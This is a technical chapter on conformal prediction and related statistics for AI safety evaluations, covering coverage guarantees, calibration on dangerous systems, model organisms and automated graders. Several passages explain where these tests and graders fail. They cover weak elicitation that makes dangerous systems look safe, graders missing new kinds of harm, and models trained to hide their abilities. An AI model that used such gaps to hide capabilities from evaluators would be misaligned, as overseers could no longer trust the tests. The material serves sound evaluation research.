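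## Conformal bounds and the averages they guarantee

Conformal prediction compares a new case with earlier cases whose outcomes are known. It guarantees average coverage for data from any distribution, whatever the shape of its tail, provided that all the cases are exchangeable (reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution). However, it predicts the outcome of the next case and doesn't estimate a rate, and very high coverage levels require a lot of data.

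### The algorithm and its proof

Split conformal prediction requires a score function *s(x, y)*, which measures how badly an outcome *y* fits what the evaluator has observed about a case, *x*. Suppose an evaluator wants an upper limit on a new AI system's result in an expensive hacking test. The evaluator could fit a model *f* that predicts the result from cheap benchmarks, using separate data, and take *s(x, y)* = *y* − *f(x)*, the amount by which a system exceeds its prediction. The procedure is then:

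1. Calculate the score $S_i = s(X_i, Y_i)$ of each of the *n* calibration cases.
2. Sort these scores and take the *k*-th smallest as the threshold $\hat q$, where $k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up.
3. For the new case, output every outcome whose score is at most the threshold: $C(x)=\{y : s(x,y)\le \hat q\}$.

With 39 earlier systems and α = 0.05, *k* is 38, so the threshold is the second-largest score. If that score is 12 percentage points and the model predicts 20% for the new system, the set contains every result up to 32%.

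The proof of coverage uses only ranks. The set contains the true outcome exactly when the new case's score is no larger than the *k*-th smallest calibration score. If there are no ties, this happens exactly when the new score is among the *k* smallest of all *n* + 1 scores. Exchangeability makes every rank equally likely for the new score, so

$$P(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1}))=\frac{k}{n+1}\ge 1-\alpha.$$

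Ties can only raise the coverage. Without ties, coverage exceeds the target by less than 1/(*n* + 1), because rounding up adds less than one to *k*.

The formula for *k* uses *n* + 1 instead of *n* because the new case is ranked along with the *n* calibration cases. With 20 calibration cases, the ordinary 95% quantile is the 19th-smallest score, which gives coverage of 19/21, or 90.5%. The corrected quantile is the 20th-smallest score, which gives coverage of 95.2%.

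The proof does not depend on the quality of the predictive model. A bad model gives large scores and therefore wide sets, but the coverage stays the same. However, the evaluator must choose the score function without using the calibration outcomes. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that even choosing between two models by their error on the calibration set invalidates the guarantee.

Exchangeability is more plausible for prompts than for AI systems. An evaluator can draw calibration prompts and new prompts at random from the same source. But a new frontier model is usually more capable than its predecessors, so its score may not be equally likely to take every rank among theirs.

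### A set for the next case is not an interval for *p*

Applying the method directly to repeated trials of one system can give a 99.9% coverage guarantee without showing that the success rate *p* is at most 0.1%. Suppose a trial scores 1 if it shows the dangerous behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. After 999 clean trials, with α = 0.001, the threshold is 0 and the prediction set for the next trial contains only "safe". The coverage guarantee is 99.9%, but the exact 95% upper bound on *p* is 0.3%.

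The two figures differ because the coverage guarantee averages over all possible results of the 999 trials. If a system's true *p* is 0.2%, all 999 trials are clean 13.5% of the time. The set then contains only "safe" and misses the next outcome with probability 0.2%, twice the permitted rate. In the other 86.5% of experiments, at least one trial shows the behaviour, so the set contains both outcomes and can't miss. The overall miss rate is 0.027%, well below the permitted 0.1%, but anyone who took 0.1% as an upper bound on *p* after 999 clean trials would be wrong.

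Evaluators who want to bound a fixed rate should use the exact binomial interval. Conformal prediction suits outcomes that vary from case to case, such as how a new system will score or how many attempts a new prompt will withstand.

### The limit at 1/(*n* + 1)

Among *n* + 1 exchangeable scores without ties, the new one is the largest with probability 1/(*n* + 1). So even if the evaluator uses the largest calibration score as the threshold, the prediction set will miss the true outcome with that probability. When α is below 1/(*n* + 1), the formula gives a rank above *n*, but there are only *n* calibration scores. By convention the threshold is then infinite, and the set contains every possible outcome.

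Coverage of 99.9% therefore requires at least 999 calibration cases, and 99.99% requires 9,999. Collecting that many prompts is feasible, but even the 19 frontier AI systems needed for 95% coverage may be hard to find.

An infinite bound is valid but useless, although it makes the lack of data obvious. A finite bound can be more misleading when the calibration set is barely large enough to produce one, because the bound is then the largest calibration score. That score could easily be much higher or lower in another calibration set of the same size.

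### Coverage with the calibration set actually drawn

The rank argument guarantees coverage on average over both calibration sets and new cases. If the cases are independent draws from one distribution, the actual coverage varies between calibration sets, following the Beta distribution given earlier. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, express the same result using binomial probabilities.

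Let *J* = *n* − *k* be the number of calibration scores ranked above the threshold, and let *E* be a miss rate that the evaluator wants to stay within. Real coverage is below 1 − *E* only if the threshold is below the true (1 − *E*) quantile of the scores. For that to happen, at most *J* of the *n* calibration scores can lie above this quantile. If the scores have no ties, each of them lies above it with probability *E*, so

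$$P(\text{real miss rate}>E)=\sum_{j=0}^{J}\binom{n}{j}E^{\,j}(1-E)^{n-j}.$$

When the threshold is the largest score, *J* is zero and the formula reduces to $(1-E)^n$, the expression behind the rule of three. With 999 calibration cases and a 99.9% target, the real miss rate has a 37% chance of exceeding 0.1% and a 5% chance of exceeding 0.3%.

To be 95% confident that real coverage reaches the target, the evaluator has to choose a higher threshold or collect more cases. With 999 cases and a 95% target, it is enough to use the 39th-largest score instead of the 50th-largest. At the extreme levels there is no higher score to choose, and the minimum number of cases roughly triples:

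| Target coverage | Cases needed for average coverage | Cases needed for 95% confidence in real coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 59 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

Despite the shared arithmetic, this stronger guarantee gives no interval for a fixed *p*. Coppola and Mazo report that three earlier works on the safety of control systems had used it as one. Their counterexample has two trials and a version of the method that predicts "safe" unless both trials were unsafe. The theorem guarantees that the set has coverage of at least 1 − *E* with probability at least *E*². If the true rate of unsafe outcomes is above *E*, the set reaches that coverage only when both trials are unsafe and it contains both outcomes. In that case, anyone who gets the prediction "safe" and concludes that the rate is at most *E* will be wrong every time. The theorem still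 holds because the method gives the uninformative set of both outcomes with probability at least *E*².

For continuous scores, Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, derives simpler bounds on real coverage. An older bound, which Duchi proves again in a few lines, allows a shortfall of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$ with confidence 1 − δ, whatever the target. Duchi's sharper version depends on α, and its main term is

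$$\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}\ln\frac1\delta}.$$

With 1,000 cases, a 95% target and 95% confidence, the older bound allows actual coverage to fall 3.9 percentage points below the target. Duchi's full bound allows a shortfall of 2.1 points, and the exact binomial calculation allows 1.3. At a 99.9% target, the three figures are 3.9, 0.87 and 0.37 points. Evaluators studying rare misses should therefore use the binomial formula for the basic method. Duchi's technique is more useful for coverage within groups, where there is no exact formula for the general case.

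### A lower bound on the time to an unsafe answer

Davidov, Freidkin and colleagues (2025) apply conformal methods to individual prompts in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*. For each prompt *x*, *T* is the number of answers a model generates up to and including the first unsafe one. They want a lower bound *L(x)* that satisfies *T* ≥ *L(x)* for 90% of new prompts.

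If evaluators knew a prompt's elicitation probability *e(q)*, they could easily calculate the bound, because *T* is at least *L* with probability $(1-e(q))^{L-1}$. For an *e(q)* of 0.001, the first unsafe answer takes 1,000 attempts on average, but the 90% lower bound is only 106. Evaluators don't know *e(q)*, so Davidov and colleagues train a regression model to estimate any quantile of *T* from a prompt, then calibrate the model on other prompts. After that, calculating a bound for a new prompt takes one run of the regression model and no sampled answers.

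Calibration is difficult because *T* is often unknown. If an evaluator generates 500 answers to a prompt and all are safe, *T* is more than 500 but could be 501 or ten million. Medical statisticians have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and they call such observations censored. Treating 500 as the true value would make the prompt look riskier than it is, and leaving out all such prompts would remove the safest ones from the data.

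Medical researchers can't usually choose when to stop observing each patient, but evaluators can choose how many answers to generate for each prompt. Davidov and colleagues use this freedom in four steps:

1. Set a maximum run length $m_i$ for each calibration prompt, based on a fairly high quantile from the regression model.
2. Select the prompt for testing with a known probability $\pi_i$. If selected, generate up to $m_i$ answers, which is enough to check any lower candidate bound.
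3. Give each selected prompt a weight of $1/\pi_i$, so that it also represents similar prompts that weren't selected.
4. For each quantile level τ, estimate how often an unsafe answer comes before the predicted quantile $\hat q_\tau$, and use the highest level at which this estimated miss rate is still within α.

The estimate in the last step is

$$\hat\alpha(\tau)=\frac1n\sum_{i\ \text{selected}}\frac{\mathbf 1\{T_i<\hat q_\tau(X_i)\}}{\pi_i}.$$

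This is the weighting used in importance sampling, and here too a few large weights can make the estimate unstable. The selection probabilities determine how large the weights get. A simple rule gives every prompt the same expected number of answers, so a prompt with a run 100 times longer is tested a hundredth as often and has a weight 100 times larger. Davidov and colleagues instead minimise the average weight within the total budget *B*, which makes $\pi_i$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{m_i}$ (up to a maximum of 1), so the prompt with the longer run is tested a tenth as often.

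They also cap every run length at a number *M*, which limits the weights to at most γ = max(*nM*/*B*, 1). With confidence 1 − δ, real coverage is then at least

$$1-\alpha-\sqrt{\frac{2\gamma^2+5}{n}\ln\frac1\delta}.$$

Davidov and colleagues tested the method on the 99,442 sentences in RealToxicityPrompts. Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, wrote the second half of each sentence, and a classifier labelled the result as toxic or not. The regression model alone gave bounds that were too conservative. A simpler calibration method, which chose run lengths regardless of the prompt, gave bounds that failed too often when the budget was small. The optimised method's coverage stayed close to 90% at every budget, with little variation over five repetitions.

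The formal guarantee is looser than these results. The experiment used about 19,900 calibration prompts and a γ of 2, so the formula guarantees coverage of only 85.6% with 95% confidence. This margin of 4.4 points would be far too large for a target of 99.9%. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 21 million calibration prompts, even if every weight were 1.

The cap also limits what the method can report about very safe prompts, because no lower bound can exceed *M*. With γ = 2, *M* is twice the average budget per calibration prompt, and in the experiment it was below 2,400 at every budget. A prompt that produces one toxic answer in a million attempts would therefore get a bound below 2,400, although its true 90% bound is about 105,000.

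Davidov and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage is an average over prompts. If an evaluator selects the prompts with the highest bounds and treats them as safe, the 90% figure need not apply to them. The regression model may have given some of them high bounds because it underestimated their risk. The guarantee also assumes that new prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, and an attacker's prompts generally don't.

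### Calibrating observable groups separately

When an evaluator can tell in advance which cases are harder to predict, they can remedy uneven coverage by dividing the cases into groups by something observable and calculating a separate threshold for each group. They then compare a new case only with calibration cases from its own group. Since these cases are exchangeable with one another, the rank argument guarantees average coverage within the group. Angelopoulos and colleagues present this method as a form of Mondrian conformal prediction.

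Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) tested conformal intervals on 50 AI agents in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation*. They scored each agent hourly by combining benchmark results (35%), user adoption (25%), the tone of online comments (20%) and the health of the surrounding software project (20%). They then forecast each score 24 hours ahead with an 80% conformal interval. Average coverage across the agents was 80.4%, close to the target.

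Gao and colleagues classed 15 agents as volatile because the tone of comments differed widely between online platforms. Coverage for these agents was only 64.6%. Calibrating them as a separate group raised it to 80.4% and made their intervals 22% wider on average. Coverage for the 35 stable agents stayed at 80%. Two of the volatile agents still had coverage below 75%, which the guarantee permits because it applies only to the group's average.

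The published figures are not fully consistent. If 35 agents had 80% coverage and 15 had 64.6%, the overall average would be about 75%, not 80.4%. The paper also gives the number of volatile agents below 75% before separate calibration as five in one place and 11 in another. The direction of the effect is plausible, since a single threshold for all agents will be too low for those with larger forecast errors, but its size is uncertain. The scores measure quality and popularity, so the experiment doesn't show how well such intervals would work for dangerous capabilities.

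Calibrating each group separately at 99.9% coverage requires at least 999 calibration cases per group, so ten groups need at least 9,990. A group with fewer than 999 gets an infinite threshold. The evaluator also has to define the groups before looking at the calibration outcomes.

Duchi analyses a method that handles overlapping groups, such as prompts in a particular language and prompts about chemistry. Instead of calculating one threshold per group, it fits a threshold that depends on all the group memberships of a case. For independent cases and *d* groups, coverage in a group *G* falls short of the target by at most a constant times

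$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{P(G)}\cdot\frac{d\ln n}{n}}$$

with high probability. A group that makes up 1% of cases has a margin ten times as large as one that includes every case. Duchi also proves that no method can improve on this rate in general, so small groups are inherently harder to cover reliably.

An evaluator can group prompts by language or topic because these are known before the test. The true capability level of a new system isn't known, so calibrating by level instead requires testing each possible level in turn.

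### Replacing the infinite bound with a fitted tail

Regulators sometimes require protection against events so rare that ordinary conformal prediction returns an infinite bound. In *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) fit a generalised Pareto distribution, the tail model described earlier, to the highest calibration scores. They then obtain a finite bound by using the fitted tail to estimate a quantile beyond the largest score.

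The estimate alone isn't a safe threshold because it can be too low, so Pasche and colleagues use the upper end of a confidence interval for the quantile. They divide the permitted error into two parts, $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. Let *U* be the upper end of an interval that contains the true $(1-\alpha_1)$ quantile of the scores with probability at least $1-\alpha_2$. A new, independent score is at or below that quantile with probability at least $1-\alpha_1$. If both events happen, the new score is no larger than *U*, so

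$$P(S_{n+1}\le U)\ge(1-\alpha_1)(1-\alpha_2).$$

Setting both parts to α/2 makes the right-hand side slightly more than 1 − α. For 99.9% coverage, the evaluator would need a 99.95% confidence interval for the 99.95% quantile.

This restores a finite bound at any coverage level, but average coverage now depends on the confidence interval being correct, which requires the Pareto distribution to describe the scores accurately well beyond the data. The original guarantee did not need this assumption because it held for every distribution. Like the forecasts from the worst queries, the new guarantee can also fail if the calibration set lacks a rare kind of case.

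Pasche and colleagues tested several versions on simulated data with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration cases and permitted miss rates from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. The version that used the fitted quantile directly gave too little coverage when the calibration set was small and the target coverage was high. The best version used a profile-likelihood interval, which contains the quantiles that remain plausible after refitting the rest of the tail model. With heavy-tailed noise and perfect initial predictions, this version reached the target on average in every setting. With predictions from a neural network, it fell slightly short only at a miss rate of one in 100,000 with the largest calibration set.

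The calculation became unstable when there was too little data for the target. With 1,000 cases, the interval for the most extreme target was calculated from 50 scores, and the software failed to find its upper end in 85% of repetitions. Pasche and colleagues recommend slightly changing the point at which the tail begins, or using a bootstrap interval if that doesn't work. The bootstrap always gave a finite answer but was slightly too low for the rarest events. In all the simulations, the noise was either normal or heavy-tailed in a way that the Pareto model describes well, so they don't show how badly the method does when the model is wrong.

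One test used the daily flow of the river Aare in Bern, with ten years of records for calibration and 38 for testing. Ordinary conformal bounds were infinite at the two highest coverage levels. The extreme version gave finite bounds and met its targets with every forecasting model tried. At the highest level, 99.99%, a method with exactly the permitted miss rate would average only 1.4 days above the bound in the 38 years. If days were independent, a method with twice that rate would still have at most one such day about 23% of the time.

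## Coverage that holds at each true capability level

Suppose that 99% of AI systems are safe, with a success rate *p* of 0.001 on some dangerous task, and the other 1% are dangerous, with a *p* of 0.05. An evaluator who knows these figures runs 20 trials on a new system and reports a 95% credible set, defined here as the smallest set of levels (safe or dangerous) whose combined probability, given the results, is at least 95%. If the system fails all 20 trials, the probability that it is dangerous is 0.4%, so the set contains only "safe". But a dangerous system fails all 20 trials 36% of the time. The credible set therefore includes the true level for 99.6% of all systems but only 64% of dangerous ones.

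As in the earlier example with low, medium and high systems, the calculation is correct, but the rare level hardly affects the average. To guarantee 95% coverage for dangerous systems, however common they are, the evaluator needs a method that doesn't use their share.

### Testing each level in turn

Jerzy Neyman described the general method in 1937. For each level *y*, the evaluator chooses a set *A(y)* of test results that systems at that level produce with probability at least 1 − α. The report then contains every level that is compatible with the observed result *x*:

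$$C(x)=\{y : x\in A(y)\}.$$

If a system's true level is *y*, the report includes *y* exactly when the result falls in *A(y)*, which happens with probability at least 1 − α. The Clopper–Pearson interval is constructed the same way, with values of *p* in place of levels.

In the example, a clean result is the strongest possible evidence against the dangerous level. The evaluator can exclude that level after *n* clean trials only if a dangerous system would produce *n* clean trials at most 5% of the time. This requires $0.95^n \le 0.05$, so *n* must be at least 59. The table compares the credible set with the results of testing each level at α = 0.05. The tests reject "safe" after too many successes and "dangerous" after too few.

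| Successes | Credible set, 20 trials | Level tests, 20 trials | Level tests, 59 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | safe | safe or dangerous | safe |
| 1 | safe or dangerous | dangerous | safe or dangerous |
| 2 | safe or dangerous | dangerous | dangerous |
| 3 or more | dangerous | dangerous | dangerous |
| Coverage if safe | over 99.9% | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| Coverage if dangerous | 64% | 100% | 95.2% |

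With 20 trials, the level tests can exclude "safe" but never "dangerous". A Bayesian evaluator with even prior odds would report the same sets, so the disagreement in the first three rows comes entirely from the 99-to-1 prior.

A better rule can't remove the need for more trials. Suppose the evaluator may decide whether to exclude the dangerous level partly by a random draw. The best such rule excludes this level only after a clean result, which is the strongest evidence that a system is safe. To keep 95% coverage, the rule can exclude the level for at most 5% of dangerous systems. Since 35.8% of dangerous systems produce a clean result, it can do so after only 0.05/0.358 = 14% of clean results. Safe systems are clean 98% of the time, so the rule still includes "dangerous" for about 86% of them. No rule with 95% coverage for dangerous systems does better, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which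 identifies the most powerful test between two fully specified hypotheses. With 40 trials, the best rule still includes "dangerous" for 63% of safe systems.

Real levels contain systems with different success rates. If "dangerous" means a *p* of 0.05 or more, the evaluator can exclude that level only after rejecting every value in the range. When no trial succeeds, 0.05 is the hardest value to reject, so 59 trials are still enough. But if "safe" means any *p* below 0.05, the report will almost always include "dangerous" for safe systems close to that limit, just as the earlier tests lost power near their thresholds.

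Results also depend on factors other than the capability level, such as prompt quality, which statisticians call nuisance parameters. To preserve the guarantee, the evaluator must keep a level unless the result would be improbable under every possible value of these parameters. *Classification under Nuisance Parameters and Generalized Label Shift in Likelihood-Free Inference* (2024) constructs such sets for problems in which researchers have an accurate simulator. The sets are valid whatever the true label and nuisance parameters are, but they distinguish labels less well than standard prediction sets when conditions haven't changed. Researchers can recover some of that ability by ruling out certain nuisance values. The method can also use data from other sources if the nuisance parameters have been identified and recorded in the training data. For AI evaluations, this would require comparable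 records of how hard evaluators tried to elicit each capability.

### Calibrating on known cases of each level

Neyman's construction requires the evaluator to know how systems at each level behave in tests. Label-conditional conformal prediction instead uses calibration systems whose levels are known. It applies the split conformal method separately to each level, comparing the new system only with the calibration systems at that level.

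Let $n_y$ be the number of known systems at level *y*, and let $S_i$ measure how unusual system *i* looks for a system at that level. For the dangerous level, the score could simply be higher when a system shows fewer successes. The evaluator provisionally assumes that the new system is at level *y*, calculates its score $S_{\text{new}}$ and finds the p-value

$$p_y=\frac{1+\#\{i: Y_i=y,\ S_i\ge S_{\text{new}}\}}{n_y+1}.$$

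The report includes *y* if this p-value is greater than α. Since the new system's true level is unknown, the evaluator repeats the comparison for every level.

The proof is the earlier rank argument applied within one level. If the new system really is at level *y*, its score is exchangeable with the $n_y$ calibration scores. The p-value is at most α only if the new score is among the $\lfloor\alpha(n_y+1)\rfloor$ largest, where the brackets mean rounding down. Without ties, this has probability

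$$\frac{\lfloor\alpha(n_y+1)\rfloor}{n_y+1}\le\alpha.$$

Ties can only make the p-value larger. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee holds for every level that occurs with positive probability, and that the relevant sample size is the number of cases at that level.

With $n_y$ known systems at a level, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n_y+1)$, so the evaluator needs at least 19 known systems to exclude that level at α = 0.05. With only one, as for OpenAI's Critical cyber level, the p-value can't go below one half. If a level has no known systems, its p-value is always 1 and the report always includes it.

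This last limitation isn't specific to conformal methods. Without examples or assumptions, the evaluator can't rule out that dangerous and safe systems have the same distribution of test results. If they do, a rule that includes "dangerous" for 95% of dangerous systems must also include it for 95% of safe ones. Because the evaluator can never rule this out from the tests, the rule must be this cautious even when the distributions differ.

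Nineteen cases are the minimum for excluding a level, but they may not be enough in practice. Suppose the evaluator has 19 known dangerous systems like those in the example, each with a *p* of 0.05, but doesn't know that rate. The evaluator runs 59 trials on each of them and on a new system, and the new system's trials are all clean. There is a 61% chance that at least one of the 19 is also clean, in which case the p-value is at least 2/20 and the report must include "dangerous". With 100 trials per system, the chance falls to 11%. Neyman's construction needs only 59 trials on the new system because the evaluator assumes the success rate of dangerous systems.

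*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) identifies two further drawbacks of this method. The prediction sets are larger when levels are hard to tell apart, and the evaluator has to divide the calibration data among all the levels. But coverage at each level remains valid when the shares of the levels change, because the proof does not use those shares.

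For example, in an image classification experiment in *Powerful batch conformal prediction for classification* (2024), the calibration sample was 10% birds, 30% cats and 60% dogs, while each test batch had two birds, three cats and no dogs. Methods that pooled all the calibration images could miss their coverage target by a wide margin. Methods that calibrated each class separately had the correct coverage.

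### When systems at a level change

Both methods can become invalid if new dangerous systems behave differently in tests from the ones the evaluator assumed or observed. Suppose their success rate under the same test procedure is 0.01 instead of 0.05. They would then complete 59 trials without a success 55% of the time, so coverage at the dangerous level would fall from 95% to 45%, and the evaluator's calculations would not show the drop.

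If the probability of every set of scores at a capability level changes by at most δ, coverage at that level falls by at most δ. For example, a δ of 0.1 reduces guaranteed coverage from 95% to 85%. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) derives more detailed bounds for new data without labels. Its method uses a classifier's predictions as substitute labels, and the overall coverage bound depends on the classifier's error on the original data and on how far the data within each class have shifted. On standard image datasets, the method reduced the loss of coverage but produced larger prediction sets.

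*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that no rule can recover the correct threshold for every class from unlabelled data if the shift is unrestricted, so someone still has to justify a limit on the shift. For capability levels, this means that running more tests on new systems can't replace finding out which of them are dangerous.

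Physicists face a similar problem when they search for particles or decays that might produce only a few events. Pagano (2026), in *Silent coverage failures in rare-event searches*, tested several methods on simulated experiments, with and without deliberate errors in the assumed model. Without these errors, a method calibrated by Neyman's construction had coverage of 89.7% to 90.3% at all 29 signal strengths tested, against a target of 90%. A conformal method calibrated on average coverage also averaged 90%, but its coverage was only 86% at some signal strengths.

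In the errors most relevant to AI evaluation, the detector missed more of the signal than the analysis assumed. In a simple counting experiment with six expected signal events, an 80% loss of detection efficiency reduced the coverage of the upper limits from 94.5% to 41%. In a simulated dark-matter search that also used event energies, a uniform 50% loss reduced coverage from 95.6% to 45.3%. A goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether data are consistent with a model, rejected the wrong model only about 5% of the time, no more often than it rejects a correct one. Pagano calls such failures "silent". A detector that catches half the events produces the same data as a perfect detector observing a signal half as strong.

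Weak elicitation has the same effect. If prompts draw out a dangerous behaviour half as often as the evaluator assumes, the results look the same as those of a safer system. Extra background events instead make an upper limit more cautious, but they also produce false discoveries.

Pagano tested a remedy in the counting experiment by adding the possible error to the model as an unknown quantity and constraining it with an independent calibration measurement. This restored coverage to at least 90% in all the cases he tested, but made the intervals up to 1.6 times as long. He chose the errors as stress tests, so their sizes don't indicate how large such errors are in real experiments. In AI evaluation, the closest equivalent to the calibration measurement is a positive control, a test on a system known to have the capability.

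### Deliberately trained models as stand-ins

Since real dangerous systems are scarce, evaluators could calibrate on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to show a harmful behaviour so that they can study it. These models don't have to resemble real dangerous systems in every way. It is enough that they look at least as safe in the tests. More precisely, if $S$ is the score for the dangerous level, coverage holds for real systems whenever

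$$P(S_{\text{real}}>t)\le P(S_{\text{stand-in}}>t)\quad\text{for every threshold } t.$$

A threshold that retains 95% of the stand-ins then retains at least 95% of the real systems too.

Existing model organisms may be too easy to detect to meet this condition. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 of them with the models they were finetuned from. The differences in internal activations clearly revealed the subject of the finetuning and overpowered the traces of ordinary chat training. The paper concludes that such traces are artificially strong compared with those of realistic training. An evaluator who calibrated a score on these traces would set a threshold that only obviously altered models meet, and might exclude the dangerous level for a real system with fainter traces. The paper recommends mixing as much unrelated data into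 the training as possible while preserving the intended behaviour.

Narrow training can also damage a model's other abilities. *How to train your model organism* (2026) compares organisms that show the target behaviour at similar rates but differ greatly in how well they hold a conversation. It argues that results from damaged organisms may not generalise, and proposes checking general chat ability and factual knowledge as well as the target behaviour. The effect on coverage is unclear, because a damaged model might do worse in capability tests, which would make the threshold more cautious, or it might behave strangely and be easier to recognise.

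Stand-ins are also more plausible for some purposes than others. Developers can train a capable model to hide its abilities and check whether tests detect this, but training a stand-in for a capability that no existing model has is much harder. Variants of one base model are also not independent cases. If 19 variants all behave the same way in the tests, they provide about as much information as a single system, for which the smallest possible p-value is one half.

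### Calibration without known levels

*Beyond Prediction* (Zheng, Zhou and Zhu, 2026) proposes LatentCP, a method for problems in which nobody observes the true state, even for past cases. It requires only past observations and a model of how each possible state produces them. In the paper's main example, the state is the underlying wildfire risk of an area and the observation is the number of fires. For AI systems, the state could be the capability level and the observation could be the number of successes in a test.

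LatentCP first uses ordinary conformal prediction to construct a set $C_\gamma$ that contains the next case's observation with probability at least 1 − γ, for some γ smaller than α. It then keeps every state θ that would produce an observation in that set often enough:

$$P_\theta(Y\in C_\gamma)\ge 1-\frac{\gamma}{\alpha}.$$

The method works because the probability that the true state assigns to observations outside $C_\gamma$ averages at most γ over cases. By Markov's inequality, this probability exceeds γ/α in at most a fraction α of cases, so the method excludes the true state in at most that fraction.

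This guarantee is again an average over the population. In the example of safe and dangerous systems, 97.4% of systems have no successes in 20 trials. With γ = 0.03 and a very large calibration sample, $C_\gamma$ therefore contains only the result "no successes". At α = 0.05, LatentCP keeps a level if its systems produce this result at least 40% of the time. Safe systems do so 98% of the time and dangerous ones 36%, so the method reports "safe" for every new system. Coverage is 99% on average but zero for dangerous systems. Zheng and colleagues suggest choosing γ on separate data to make the sets as small as possible, which would favour γ = 0.03 here.

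LatentCP also produces its result before anyone tests the new system, using only background information such as the system's size or developer. In simulations, it reached its 90% target even when different states produced identical observations, while several Bayesian and likelihood methods often fell short. However, it needs a correct model of how each state produces results, and an evaluator who has such a model can instead use Neyman's construction to get coverage at each capability level.

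### From individual sets to prevalence

Coverage at the dangerous level also makes it possible to bound π, the share of dangerous systems in a population. If reports include "dangerous" for at least 1 − α of dangerous systems, then the share of all reports that include it is at least π(1 − α). Therefore

$$\pi\le\frac{P(\text{report includes "dangerous"})}{1-\alpha}.$$

Suppose an evaluator tests 60 systems drawn at random from the population and no report includes "dangerous". The exact 95% upper bound on the share of reports that do is 4.9%. Dividing by 0.95 gives an upper bound on π of 5.1%. The evaluator doesn't need to know how often reports on safe systems include "dangerous", because such reports can only raise the bound.

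Reports that include "dangerous" for safe systems can raise the upper bound on π a lot. With the 59-trial tests described earlier, 5.7% of safe systems get such a report. Among 60 safe systems, there would typically be about three, which would make the upper bound 13%. If the evaluator can show that at least a share *f* of safe systems get such reports, subtracting *f* from both the top and the bottom of the fraction gives a smaller upper bound that is still valid. With three such reports and *f* = 5.7%, the upper bound falls to 7.5%.

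For conformal sets, the evaluator also has to allow for chance variation in the calibration set, because all 60 systems share the same one. A bad threshold would affect all 60 reports, so the reports are independent only once the calibration set is fixed. The evaluator therefore needs a lower bound on the coverage that this particular set provides. With 19 known dangerous systems and no tied scores, that coverage is at least 82% with 97.5% confidence. Combining this with a 97.5% confidence bound on the share of reports that include "dangerous" gives an upper bound on π of 7.2%, with overall confidence of 95%. Calibrating on more known dangerous systems would bring the upper bound closer to 5%.

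This bound describes the population from which the 60 systems came and says little about next year's systems.

### Errors by automated graders

The same reasoning applies to the scoring of individual responses. Evaluators often use another language model to flag harmful responses, because people can't read them all. If this grader flags at least a share *s* of harmful responses, the overall share of flagged responses is at least *sp*. Dividing the upper bound on the flagged share by *s* therefore gives an upper bound on *p*.

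If the grader flags none of 300 independent responses, the upper bound on the flagged share is 1%. If the grader catches only 80% of harmful responses, the upper bound on the harmful share, *p*, is 1.24%. The evaluator usually has to estimate the share of harmful responses the grader catches, *s*, as well. Suppose the grader flags all 59 responses in a separate sample that people have confirmed to be harmful. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error for each estimate gives an *s* of at least 94% and an upper bound on *p* of 1.3%. If the sample has only ten harmful responses and the grader flags all of them, the upper bound on *p* is 1.8%.

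Evaluators can also use the label-conditional method to calibrate the grader's threshold, treating responses known to be harmful as one class. Harmful responses are much easier to collect than dangerous systems. With 999 independent examples of harmful responses, evaluators can set a threshold that misses at most one in a thousand on average, though it may also flag many harmless responses.

False alarms are easier to correct than misses. People can review every flagged response and discard the mistakes, but finding missed cases would require reading the unflagged ones. If harmful responses are rare, a random sample of unflagged responses will contain hardly any. Evaluators therefore have to estimate *s* from examples they have collected or written, and a new model's harmful responses may be subtler than those examples. The same kind of change within a class invalidates coverage for systems.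 A grader that misses every instance of a new kind of harm can still have a high *s* on the old examples.

### How likely a flagged system is to be dangerous

The probability that a flagged system is dangerous can be far below 95% even when coverage for dangerous systems is 95%. Suppose a procedure flags 95% of dangerous systems and 5% of safe ones, and 1% of systems are dangerous. Out of 10,000 systems, it flags 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones, so only about 16% of flagged systems are dangerous.

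| Share of systems that are dangerous | Chance that a flagged system is dangerous | Chance that an unflagged system is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 16% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 50% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 83% | 1.3% |

These probabilities depend on prevalence, whereas the 5% error rates do not. A regulator deciding whether a test is good enough to require should ask how often it misses dangerous systems. A developer deciding what to do about one flagged system also needs to know how likely that system is to be dangerous, which the level tests can't determine without an estimate of prevalence. If the chance is 16%, the developer should normally investigate further before treating the flag as a finding.

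### The false confidence theorem

The opening example depends on a prior that strongly favours "safe". *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) shows that a related problem affects probability distributions over unknown quantities much more generally, including those from priors meant to be neutral.

Satellite operators calculate the probability that two satellites will collide from noisy estimates of their paths. If the estimates are poor, the calculation spreads the probability over a wide area, so little of it falls in the small region where a collision would occur. When the standard error of the relative position is ten times the satellites' combined size, the calculated probability can't exceed 0.5%, even if the satellites are about to hit each other. Worse data therefore make the operator more confident that the satellites are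 safe. A NASA team used a high-risk threshold of 0.044%, but once the standard error is more than about 34 times the combined size, the calculated probability can't reach even that threshold, whatever the estimated positions are.

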